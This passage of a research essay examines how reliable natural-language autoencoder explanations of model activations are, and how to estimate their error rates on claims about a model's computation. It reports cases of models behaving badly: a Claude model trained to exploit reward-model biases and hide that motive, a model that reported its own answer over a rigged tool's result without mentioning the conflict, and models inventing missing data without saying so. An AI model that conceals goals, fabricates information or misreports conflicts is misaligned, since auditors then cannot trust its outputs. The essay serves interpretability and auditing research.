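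The secret-word test also conflicts with context accuracy because it relies on details that seem out of place. If the prompt never mentions the moon, a judge of context claims would mark "a text about the moon" as false, even though the same words count as a success in the secret-word test. A reader trained to remove every detail that the text doesn't support could improve its e_C by deleting the only sign of the secret.

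Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model with a more elaborate secret. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the reward models used to train chatbots. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents with an NLA could discover this motive without access to the model's training data, and some NLA explanations named the Oxford study. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases without connecting them to reward models. The researchers scored each audit by whether the final report identified the motive. An agent can discard false leads before it writes a report, so we can't infer the number of false leads from its success.

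Another test adds a concept directly to the activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models detect these injected concepts. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* (Viswanath) reports a similar experiment in which an NLA named all 24 concepts, including elephants, betrayal and justice, and gave no reading for random vectors. Viswanath also describes splitting each concept into a part the model could report and a remainder it couldn't. The NLA detected the remainder even when the model denied having an injected thought.

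The 24 concepts were not a random sample, because they came from categories that models had been best at reporting in Lindsey's work. If they had been random, the 95 percent interval for recall would run from 86 to 100 percent. The reader reported no concept when given random vectors, which is useful evidence that it does not always find something. The experiment establishes only that the concept was present in the activation. A claim that the model was thinking about betrayal, or would act on the thought, needs further evidence. Bazzani and Mossing's version used 58 concepts and ordinary web documents, and scored whether each explanation was noticeably about the injected concept. It also did not score the explanation's other claims.

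Facts can also be latent, meaning that a model has picked them up but can't or won't report them. Bazzani and Mossing tested explanations for such facts using blog posts, old books and student essays. Their judge listed each distinct claim that the explanations made about the latent fact, and could answer that there was none. These answers provide most of the data needed to compute an error rate. But Bazzani and Mossing report accuracy averaged over the possible answers, with partial credit when the claims conflict, so missing claims and false claims both lower the score.

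These claims are also hard to classify as claims about context or computation. "The writer's first language is Japanese" is a claim about the text's author, and the researchers can check it against their records. It is evidence about computation only if the verbalizer got it from the activation and the target model had inferred it. If the model had wrongly inferred that a Korean student was Japanese, an NLA that correctly reported this inference would be marked wrong.

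Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test comes closest to providing an error rate. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because required information was missing, and kept the cases where the model reliably invented the information without saying so. They averaged the activations around the invented value and had the NLA write 48 explanations. A judge scored each explanation from 0 to 10 for signs that the information was made up, such as "mock license records", and they counted a score of 7 or more as signaling a fabrication. Only about 1 percent of explanations from transcripts without a fabrication scored that high.

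Researchers can use the false-positive rate and recall to calculate the error rate for any mix of cases. Suppose that the false-positive rate is 1 percent and recall is 30 percent. If 500 of 1,000 explanations came from fabricated passages, 150 would correctly indicate fabrication and 5 would wrongly indicate it, for an error rate of 3 percent. If only 10 of the 1,000 came from fabricated passages, 3 would correctly indicate fabrication and about 10 would wrongly indicate it, for an error rate of 77 percent. The NLA separates the two kinds of passage equally well in both cases. An e_T from a balanced experiment can therefore be far too low for an audit in which the behavior is rare.

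Bazzani and Mossing avoid using this test to compare NLAs because its results vary too much between training runs. It is also debatable what a pass means. The phrase "mock license records" might mean that the model knows it is inventing data, or only that the data look like a made-up example.

### Changing the activation

The tests so far compare explanations with facts that researchers know or infer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used explanations to predict the effect of changing the model's activations. For the couplet about the carrot, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the NLA's explanation. The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into activations, and the researchers added a scaled copy of the difference between the two activations to Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break.

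With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked about half the time, and some completions were incoherent. That success rate doesn't mean half of the NLA's claims were true, because a true claim can fail the test if the reconstructor builds a poor activation or if the plan matters more at another layer. Replacing the activation outright instead of adding to it didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located its planning.

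A successful edit doesn't confirm each sentence of the explanation either. The researchers changed every relevant word at once, including words inside quotations that appear nowhere in the prompt. An invented line about a carrot became one about cheese, and both lines helped produce the new activation. The experiment supports the claim that a rabbit theme influences the ending, but it can't distinguish "the model plans to write 'rabbit'" from "the model has rabbits in mind", because the edit would work in either case.

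The edit might also have made the word "mouse" more likely everywhere, whether or not the model had a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and regard their experiment with rewarded even numbers as stronger evidence, because changing "reward" to "penalty" wouldn't directly promote odd numbers. That edit also had more effect than a random vector. But the model's original behavior depended on small details of the prompt and sampling settings, and the researchers say it doesn't seem to be reproducible through Anthropic's public interface.

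In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. To check this, they built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. This earlier result influenced the model's answer more than the tool's 492 did.

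The graph is good evidence for the claim about where 491 came from, but it doesn't test the explanations that mentioned deception. These appeared only at the misreported answer, and the researchers took them to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. That reading is reasonable, but another auditor could read the same words as evidence of intent. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each of four published NLA case studies, including this one, from a description of the behavior alone. So even if the NLA's explanation of the cause is correct, the NLA may not have been needed to find it.

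Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' largest set of interventions concerns evaluation awareness. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and marked a transcript as showing awareness if the NLA's explanation of any of them referred to a test. They compared tests with ordinary use, made the tests more realistic, and steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector that represents being tested. On all six evaluations where they tried both, adding the vector increased the signs of awareness in the NLA's explanations and subtracting it reduced them.

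Šekrst and Geld's objection about benchmark formatting applies most clearly to the comparison with ordinary use and to the realism edits, since new wording could also remove the superficial signs of a benchmark. The realism edits left awareness equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Steering doesn't change the prompt, so the prompt's format can't explain its effect. But like the injected-concept tests, steering shows only that an NLA can detect the idea of a test once someone has added it, not that the model had the idea on its own.

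| | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts marked as aware | 2 of 50; both were about designing evaluations |
| Evaluations with more than 5% of transcripts marked as aware | 10 of 16 |
| Those among the 10 where the model never wrote about being tested | 7 |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 2 in 50 as an approximate noise level. It isn't a claim-level error rate, because one suspicious explanation out of 50 is enough to mark a transcript as aware. If 1 percent of explanations wrongly mentioned a test, independently of one another, 39 percent of transcripts would be marked as aware. The NLA can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, and even the explanations of tokens next to those written suspicions didn't mention a test. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* also found that NLA explanations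 sometimes contained no clue that the model was in an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using their measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

### From tested claims to untested ones

Despite these problems, tested computation claims are a closer validation sample for e_U than context claims are, because they, like the uncheckable claims, are about the model's computation. They would also expose a reader that describes texts well but makes up claims about what the model is computing. A researcher could measure e_T by collecting every claim the reader makes about a computational fact, both in cases where the fact is present and in cases where it is absent, and counting how many are false. None of the experiments above reports both e_T and e_C for the same reader.

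Measuring e_T would remove the need to assume that claims about text and claims about computation are alike. But applying the result to untested claims would still require assuming that testable and untestable computation claims have similar error rates. The tested claims are not a random sample of all computation claims, so testing more of them wouldn't show that the rates are similar.

Experiments tend to select clear, strong effects. Denamganaï kept the hints that changed an answer, and matching controls. Bazzani and Mossing discarded questions on which the model's answers were inconsistent. Karvonen and colleagues left out edits that changed a behavior's frequency by between 15 and 50 percentage points, and cases with confounded or unstable causes. These choices make sense for a benchmark, where each case needs a clear label. In an audit, though, a model may have only partly detected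 that it is being tested, and this may have been one of several influences on its answer.

The selection could bias e_T in either direction. Planted secrets stand out, so a reader may describe them more accurately than a natural plan. But most counterfactual tests check claims about causes, while many untested claims are only about what the model represents, and a reader might be worse at describing causes than representations.

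Sorting claims by type would help a little. Suppose that 20 percent of a reader's claims about planted concepts and 60 percent of its claims about causes are false. If a quarter of its untested claims are about causes and the rest are about what the model represents, reweighting gives an estimated error rate of 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30 percent. This estimate assumes that the reader is wrong about natural concepts as often as it is about planted ones. If its error rate for natural concepts were 50 percent, the true overall rate would be 52.5 percent.

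Karvonen and colleagues defend using testable cases as a proxy for the cases that matter. Interpretability tools are most useful where nothing else can check them, so any test with known answers must use easier cases. They argue that failure on such a test is a bad sign for the harder cases, and that improvement on it can justify more trust. They add that the proxy is only as good as the overlap between what prompt edits can check and what people use the tools for. Unspoken evaluation awareness, one of their examples, has no clean counterfactual, because an edit that makes a test look less like a test also changes the task.

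Researchers can examine how well error rates carry over between the kinds of claim they can test. They could measure a reader's error rate on hints, use it to predict the rates on planted secrets and fabrications, and repeat this for many readers. The size of the prediction errors would give an empirical basis for the limits in a sensitivity analysis, which otherwise rest on judgment. If the rate for hints predicted the rate for secrets poorly, there would be little reason to expect it to work for unspoken suspicions. Accurate predictions would strengthen the case for the second step, but that step would still assume that untestable claims follow the same pattern.

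## Can signs of reliability found on checkable claims sort the uncheckable ones?

Applying the average error rate of context claims to computation claims gives every computation claim the same chance of being false. A ranking would be more useful to an auditor who has to decide which of 50 claims to follow up. A researcher can build one by looking for features, such as repetition, that distinguish true context claims from false ones, and then scoring computation claims by the same features.

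Ranking uncheckable claims by reliability requires weaker assumptions than bounding their error rate. A feature associated with truth in claims about the text only has to be associated with truth in claims about the model too. The two kinds of claim can have different error rates within each group. But a correct ranking provides less information than a bound. If thematic claims about computation are false 80 percent of the time and specific ones 95 percent, an auditor would be right to prefer the thematic claims, even though most of them would be false.

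Even the direction of a signal can change from one task to another. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 signals that take little compute, such as how improbable a token was for the target model, could predict where in a transcript an NLA's explanation would mention a threat, such as an injected instruction. They had to set each signal's direction separately for every dataset and model, because whether high or low values picked out the relevant positions varied with the threat. This is only indirect evidence about truth, since an explanation can mention a threat without being true. But a signal fitted on context claims could rank computation claims backwards, so it should first be tried on computation claims that have been tested.

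### Thematic and specific claims

The best-documented signal is specificity. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64 percent of thematic context claims are true, compared with about a quarter of claims about entities and details. If half the claims are thematic and the rest are split evenly between entities and details, ranking less specific claims higher puts a random true claim above a random false one about 70 percent of the time, counting ties as half. This is an AUC of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

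Thematic claims could be more accurate because a broad description fits more texts, so even a guess is more likely to be right. Another possible reason is that activations hold broad information more clearly than specific facts. Simple classifiers that Dingeto trained on single activations from Qwen2.5-7B recovered the gist of a text about 18 percent of the time and specific facts about 6 percent, after a correction for chance.

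The advantage of broad wording partly carries over to claims about the model's computation. If "The model suspects that this is SWE-bench" is true, then "The model suspects a test" must also be true, so the broader claim can't be false more often. But this holds only when the narrower claim implies the broader one. "The model wants to deceive the user" is broad, but it could easily be false more often than "The model has already computed 491", which doesn't imply it.

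The advantage of a clearer signal may not carry over to uncheckable claims at all. A model about to write a number or a rhyme needs some representation of that number or word, so its activations might hold it more clearly than any general attitude toward the user.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related question, in which the most selective internal features weren't the most influential. GPT-2 small completed sentences in which one of two people gives the other an object, so the model had to name the recipient. The experiment tested ten sparse autoencoder features, each of which responded to one name in the recipient's role. The more sharply a feature distinguished that role from others, the less removing it tended to change the model's answer (correlation −0.56), and the two most selective features had the two smallest effects.

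With only ten features, the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, so the pattern could be chance. A feature's selectivity is also only loosely comparable to a sentence's specificity. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever matches a concept most closely also most influences the model's behavior.

### Repetition across tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims recurred across the explanations of neighboring tokens more often than false ones did. In audits, they therefore give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens.

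Repetition makes sense as a sign of truth for context claims because the passage that makes a claim true is still in the text one token later, while a detail the reader invents may be different next time.

An internal state may not last long enough to produce repeated claims. When Opus 4.6 misreported the rigged tool's result, the explanations mentioned deception only at the misreported answer. If the model registered the discrepancy only at that moment, a rule that favors repeated claims would count against a true one.

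A reader can also repeat a false claim out of habit. The sentence about Carthage appeared every time until reinforcement learning removed it. An inherited guess that the model suspects it is being tested could likewise recur throughout a benchmark transcript.

Researchers can tell a persistent state from a persistent habit by giving the same text to different models. Torrielli and colleagues used three copies of each of four models, with one copy fine-tuned to hint at the word "moon", one at "ship" and one at "snow", all without saying the word. They gave the copies identical prompts containing none of these words. At those positions, the NLAs named the copy's own secret word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. A habit triggered by the text would have produced the same words for all three copies, so the repetition must come largely from the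 activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a weaker control for the early version of Opus 4.6 that switched languages. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model later replied in and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This makes it unlikely that the reader simply tends to mention foreign languages, but it could still have been responding to the same subtle cues in the text as the model.

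Auditors rarely have a second copy of a model that differs only in the plan they suspect. They can still compare how often the reader makes the same claim about the transcripts being audited and about unrelated transcripts in the same format. If "the model is hiding its goal" appears in 30 percent of the explanations for each group, the reader probably produces that claim regardless of the transcript.

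Even a persistent state may have little effect on what the model does. When Munigety reworded the sentences about giving, the features for names stayed active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 on the scale that measures the model's preference for the right name. So a reader could keep reporting a concept correctly after the concept had lost most of its influence.

### Deleting or changing a claim

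The third signal from the original NLA study uses the reconstructor. Researchers delete one claim from an explanation, rebuild the activation from the remaining text and measure how much the error grows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true context claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy within single transcripts, and the team calls the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

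A claim's score also depends on where it appears in the explanation. Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, cite earlier work on explanations with three paragraphs, the last of which describes the final token. Deleting the last paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while deleting both of the others hardly changed it. A claim about the model's motives in the first paragraph would therefore score close to zero whether it was true or false. Redundancy also lowers scores. The couplet explanation mentions rabbits so often that deleting one mention would probably have little effect on the reconstruction.

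Dingeto audited the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing claims instead of deleting them. A language model replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. Dingeto then measured how far the reconstruction score fell, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original explanations scored 0.84. The table shows how many of the 1,517 claims affected the score when replaced.

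| Fall in score that counts as a difference | Share of claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2 to 5.2% |
| More than 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5 to 2.9% |
| More than 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0 to 2.2% |

These shares are lower bounds because the reconstruction score isn't very sensitive. In a control with a topic the activation was known to encode, the score recovered the topic only 28 percent of the time. If the audit also caught only 28 percent of the claims it should have, the middle figure would be about 7.5 percent instead of 2.1.

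The results also depend on careful editing. One language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68 percent of the time. Most of its invalid edits changed too much text, which made claims look about seven times as important as they were. The model used for the figures in the table made valid edits 99 percent of the time.

The reconstructor still depends heavily on the explanation's general content, but almost no single detail is essential. Paraphrasing the explanation preserved 89 percent of the score, while masking all its content words left only 4 percent. The signal is a poor basis for ranking claims because nearly all of them are tied at close to zero.

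The few claims that do stand out may be false. In one of Dingeto's synthetic stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the explanation puts her at a market with a mirror. Changing her name, which the explanation got right, lowered the score by 0.01. Changing the false place lowered it by 0.10, and changing the false object lowered it by 0.11, because the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code that used these false details.

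Deleting a claim about computation tests whether its words help to rebuild the activation, and an inherited guess can help even if it is false. Šekrst and Geld argue that a check should be independent of the explanation it checks, and a reconstructor trained on the verbalizer's output is not. They contrast this reconstructor with an experiment on a model that had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had not represented the state, the replacement should not have produced that answer.

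### Other ways to read the activation

Sparse autoencoders and probes read the activation without using the NLA's text, so they are more independent than the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA explanations and sparse autoencoder features, but had trouble measuring it precisely because NLA claims are often more specific than the broad concepts that features capture.

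Agreement between features and explanations doesn't separate true claims from false ones very well. The features supported the explanations overall even though many specific claims were wrong. For example, a feature for Korean history would be consistent with both an accurate summary of the text and a claim about an invented king. Similarly, a feature for tests would be consistent with both "The text describes a test" and "The model suspects a test".

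The lack of a matching feature is also weak evidence against a claim. Auditing agents investigated the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias, which the NLA named. An auditor who required a matching feature would have rejected the most important correct claim.

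A probe answers one fixed question about an activation, so researchers can measure how often it is wrong. Dingeto gave the small model Pythia-160M extra training to keep information about 64 chosen words readable in its activations. A newly trained probe estimated whether each word had appeared in the preceding 64 tokens, and Dingeto used its estimates to score an NLA's claims about those words. The scores had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for a version of the model without the extra training. With a suitable cutoff, the probe flagged 93 percent of the false claims, and 87 percent of the claims it flagged were false.

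This is much better than the 0.70 for specificity, but it applies only to the chosen words. In a related test, Dingeto replaced correct words in the explanations with random words that weren't in the text. The AUC was 0.99 for the chosen words but only 0.66 for other words, close to the 0.70 without the extra training. So the probe's strong performance on some context claims didn't extend even to other context claims of the same form.

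Probes for claims about computation also need training examples with known answers. A researcher can easily label texts by whether they contain the word "ferry", but can't easily label activations by whether the model suspected it was being tested. If the researcher labels activations by whether the transcript came from a test, the probe may learn to recognize benchmark formatting instead.

A probe also shows what an activation stores, which may differ from what the model uses. In Dingeto's experiments, altering the activation that held the chosen words barely changed the model's behavior.

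### Agreement between readers

Another option is to compare several readers. *DECODE* (2026) does something similar for sparse autoencoder features. Three language models from different companies describe the same feature, and a program groups phrases with similar meanings. The consensus score reaches 1 when every phrase belongs to a group with phrases from all three models. A mistake shared by all three models raises the score as much as a shared correct description would.

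Medical statisticians have long studied what they can learn from agreement when there is no reference standard. Walter and Irwig warn against treating one fallible method, such as a senior clinician's diagnosis, as error-free, because this biases the estimated error rates of the others. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing who has the disease.

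Their method applies both tests to everyone in two populations. Each population has four possible outcomes: both tests are positive, both are negative, or only one of the two is positive. The four shares must add up to 100 percent, so each population supplies three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, namely the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test and the share of sick people in each population. The equations can then be solved if three assumptions hold:

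- The share of sick people differs between the populations.
- Each test has the same error rates in both populations.
- Among people with the same true condition, the two tests make their errors independently.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis found close rates of 3.0 and 3.3 percent. However, the comparison doesn't cover false positives, and both skin tests could easily give false positives for some of the same people.

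The equations also have a second solution, in which the sick and the healthy are swapped and each test is wrong about as often as it is right in the first. Researchers can rule it out only by assuming that the tests do better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for tuberculosis tests, but whether a reader's claims about computation do better than chance is part of what we want to find out.

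With three or more tests, a single population can be enough. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for any number of observers and answer categories. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Applied to readers, it would give the probability that each claim is true, which an auditor needs to rank the claims.

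The independence assumption is the main obstacle. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Readers usually share much more, including the model they started from, the activation they read and the source of their training summaries.

Suppose two readers report whether the target model suspects it is being tested in each of 1,000 transcripts. Both react to benchmark formatting, so each claims suspicion in 90 percent of the transcripts that look like a benchmark and in 10 percent of the others, whatever the model suspects. Their claims are otherwise independent.

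| | Looks like a benchmark | Doesn't look like one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| The model suspects a test | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both readers claim suspicion | 324 | 6 | 330 |
| Both readers claim it and are right | 81 | 0 | 81 |

The readers agree on 82 percent of the transcripts, including 490 where neither claims suspicion. But when both claim suspicion, they are wrong 75 percent of the time. One reader's claims of suspicion are wrong 79 percent of the time, so requiring a second reader to agree hardly helps.

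Hui and Walter's method would make the readers look accurate. Suppose 500 of the transcripts are evaluations, of which 350 look like benchmarks, and 500 are ordinary conversations, of which 50 look like benchmarks. Because the method assumes that the truth is the only reason the readers agree, it would conclude that each reader has false-positive and false-negative rates of 10 percent, and that the model suspects a test in 70 percent of the evaluations. It would also imply that only 14 percent of a reader's claims of suspicion are false, when the actual figure is 79 percent. These estimates would match the observed counts perfectly, so the researcher would have no warning that they were wrong. Adding a third reader with the same habit would make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

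*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes statistical models that allow for shared errors. Some add terms for the dependence between particular tests, and others add an unobserved characteristic of each patient that affects several tests. But the analyst has to know which tests are dependent, preferably from understanding how they work (*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*). In the example, the analyst would have to know that both readers react to benchmark formatting.

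Verbalizers can agree on unsupported details even after very different training. Zhang and Turner give two explanations of a passage about exercise machines, one from their ordinary NLA and one from the NLA that began with false summaries. Both mention rehabilitation and exercise at home, though the passage mentions neither. This agreement is equally consistent with two causes. The verbalizers may have the same associations with exercise because both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Or the target model may have made these associations itself, in which case both explanations are right about the activation.

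Researchers can measure how often readers share errors about the text. If two readers each get 30 percent of the same context claims wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9 percent of the claims. If both get the same 25 percent wrong, they share most of their errors. But independent errors about the text wouldn't guarantee independent errors about the model. Two readers might invent different quotations and still have learned the same guesses about what a model computes when given a benchmark.

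## Does training for accuracy on checkable claims make the other claims more accurate?

Developers can train a reader to make fewer false claims about the text. The effect on e_U depends on which causes of error the training removes. In the earlier example, where embellishment caused errors in both kinds of claim, e_C was 37 percent and e_U was 65 percent. If training eliminated the embellishment, e_C would fall to 10 percent and e_U to 50 percent. If it eliminated only the errors specific to claims about the text, such as invented quotations, e_C would fall to 30 percent and e_U would stay at 65 percent.

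### Error rates during ordinary training

Standard NLA training doesn't reward accuracy, but it could still make claims more accurate, because true claims about the context help the reconstruction more than false ones do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their NLAs was roughly flat, and they take this as a sign that the reward probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation.

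Assertion risk rose along with writing defects in the three open models that Lek and colleagues followed. Late in training, assertion risk and token coverage were up to 11 percentage points higher than after the warm start. The two groups used different target models, judges and warm-start summaries, so either result could be specific to its setup. Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a fall in plausible claims, which is consistent with the rise in assertion risk.

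The explanations became more useful as they became less accurate. In Lek and colleagues' test with pairs of similar texts, a judge at first gave the correct answer about two to three times as much probability when it saw the text's own explanation as when it saw the other text's. Within a few hundred updates, this ratio had grown to between 3 and 11. It grew mostly because the other text's explanation misled the judge more, which suggests that the explanations had become more distinctive.

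Scores on tests of claims about computation don't all rise and fall together either. In 12 training runs by Bazzani and Mossing, the NLAs improved at revealing secret words and injected concepts for most of training, while their hint scores stalled and their math scores fell, so no single trend in e_C could match all three.

### Rewarding true claims about the text

Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded accuracy directly. They took three NLAs that had completed 500 steps and trained them for another 50 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. For each activation, the judge compared eight explanations with the text and with four sampled continuations, and gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9. The total reward was

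reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

so a score of 9 added 0.0213 and a score of 1 subtracted the same amount. With this weight, the judge's scores accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

Claims about the text (context claims) became substantially more accurate, which is the only gain Bazzani and Mossing attribute to this step. They also found that the NLAs became less sensitive to injected concepts, but saw no other meaningful decline.

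If errors about the text and errors about computation had mostly the same causes, we would expect scores on the secret-word, hint and math-method tests to improve too. But these tests mainly measure recall, so the error rate on uncheckable claims (e_U) might have fallen without improving the scores.

The judge's instructions give little reason to expect training on checkable claims to make the other claims more accurate. They specify that claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing", but they also assign the lowest score to explanations that are mostly invented, wrong or uncheckable. An NLA with a limit of 150 tokens can therefore score higher by replacing claims about the model with true claims about the text. If it drops true and false claims about the model at the same rate, e_U stays the same and auditors get fewer of the claims they wanted.

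The new reward could plausibly have lowered sensitivity to injected concepts by teaching a reader to leave out concepts that don't fit the text. But secret words don't fit the text either, and the NLAs didn't get notably worse at revealing them. The comparison is also between each NLA and its own earlier checkpoint, so it combines the effects of the new reward and 50 more training steps. The new reward is the likelier cause of the decline, since sensitivity to injected concepts kept improving for most of ordinary training.

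A reward that takes less compute could be based only on whether each name and number in an explanation appears in the text. It would penalize "iron" in an explanation of the prompt about element 26, even if the target model had computed that word as an intermediate step toward "Fe".

In an earlier attempt, Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training. The NLA made fewer false claims, apparently because its explanations became vaguer. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA connected the event with Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA penalized throughout training described an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting", which is less likely to be false but also less informative. The 50-step version raised the judge's vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

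Vagueness could easily spread to claims about computation. "The model is weighing several considerations" is probably false less often than "The model has decided to refuse", so e_U would actually fall, but auditors would learn less from each claim.

### Rewards that don't use the text

Lek and colleagues chose not to supervise explanations with the source text, because this could steer them away from what the activation itself contains. Their method, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstruction task instead. In the earlier example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the word "horizontal" earns nothing in standard training because left and right cancel out. Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

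noisy copy = a × activation + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor has to work out which part is noise. Suppose the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up. "Horizontal" rules out up, which helps the reconstructor recover the true direction, so the explanation earns a higher reward. The full reward combines the errors at many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost no noise). In the example, "horizontal" provides about log 2 of information on average, the amount gained by ruling out half of the possibilities.

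The table compares standard training, on the left of each arrow, with Flow-NLA.

| Target model | Assertion risk | Classification accuracy | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 79.7% → 80.3% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 84.2% → 83.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

Assertion risk was 8.5 to 17 points lower with Flow-NLA, and classification accuracy hardly changed. No judge compared the explanations with the text during training, so the NLAs can't have learned to satisfy one. This makes Flow-NLA's improvement more likely than the factuality reward's to extend to computation claims. But Lek and colleagues left those claims out of their counts and warn that richer feedback doesn't guarantee that explanations are faithful to the model's mechanisms.

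Dingeto tried to reward claims that the reconstruction depends on. Two training methods raised the score they optimized, but in a separate audit, the share of specific claims that affected the reconstruction barely changed, from 2.1 percent before training to 2.5 and 2.0 percent afterward. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

Rewarding truth directly also failed to make claims more accurate in Dingeto's experiments with Pythia-160M. This may be because reinforcement learning can only strengthen explanations that the verbalizer sometimes produces. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five explanations, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7 to 68.8 percent.

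Training the target model worked much better. Dingeto trained small models to keep chosen facts readable in their activations, then trained new NLAs on those activations. The table shows how many of the NLAs' claims about synthetic stories were false in one such experiment.

| Subject of the claim | Ordinary target model | Target model trained for readability |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the target model had already read | 733 of 1,200 (61%) | 0 of 1,200 (0%) |
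| Facts it had not yet read | 698 of 800 (87%) | 706 of 800 (88%) |

The training removed every error of one kind and none of the other, even though the same verbalizer made both kinds of claim in the same explanations. This is an extreme case, because an activation can't hold a randomly chosen word that the model hasn't read yet. But a claim about computation can have the same problem if it concerns something the activation doesn't determine, such as what the model will do many words later. In some of the small models, making only certain facts readable also made the others less readable, although this didn't happen with Pythia-160M.

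### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general reason why training on checkable answers might not improve the uncheckable ones. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible action. The predicted image might show the diamond only because somebody will have tampered with the camera. People therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

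Two very different reporters would have identical loss in this training, because both are right in the simple cases. A "direct translator" puts into words what the system has computed about the diamond, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. After tampering that no person could notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is still there. If people label some of the training cases wrongly, the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

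Readers of activations face a similar ambiguity. One reader might write "the model suspects a test" when the activation contains that suspicion, and another might write it when a person with the transcript would guess so. Checking their claims about the text can't tell them apart, because they differ only when the model's processing departs from what the text suggests. The comparison is imperfect because Christiano and colleagues focus on plain facts about the world, such as where a diamond is, whereas it is unclear what would make a claim about a model's suspicions true.

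Better training data would help to some extent. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person secretly tamper with the camera and then label the case correctly, so that a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer gets it wrong. Planted facts could do the same for readers, since a judge with only the transcript would miss them. But a reporter could still pass by imitating a more thorough observer, who considers every trick a person might use. Similarly, a reader could learn what experimenters tend to plant.

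Another proposal is to reward answers that depend on the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities that fit the video. Its answers then vary with the state without describing it. NLAs already do something similar when they produce false details that vary with the activation and help the reconstructor.

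### Evidence that accuracy can generalize

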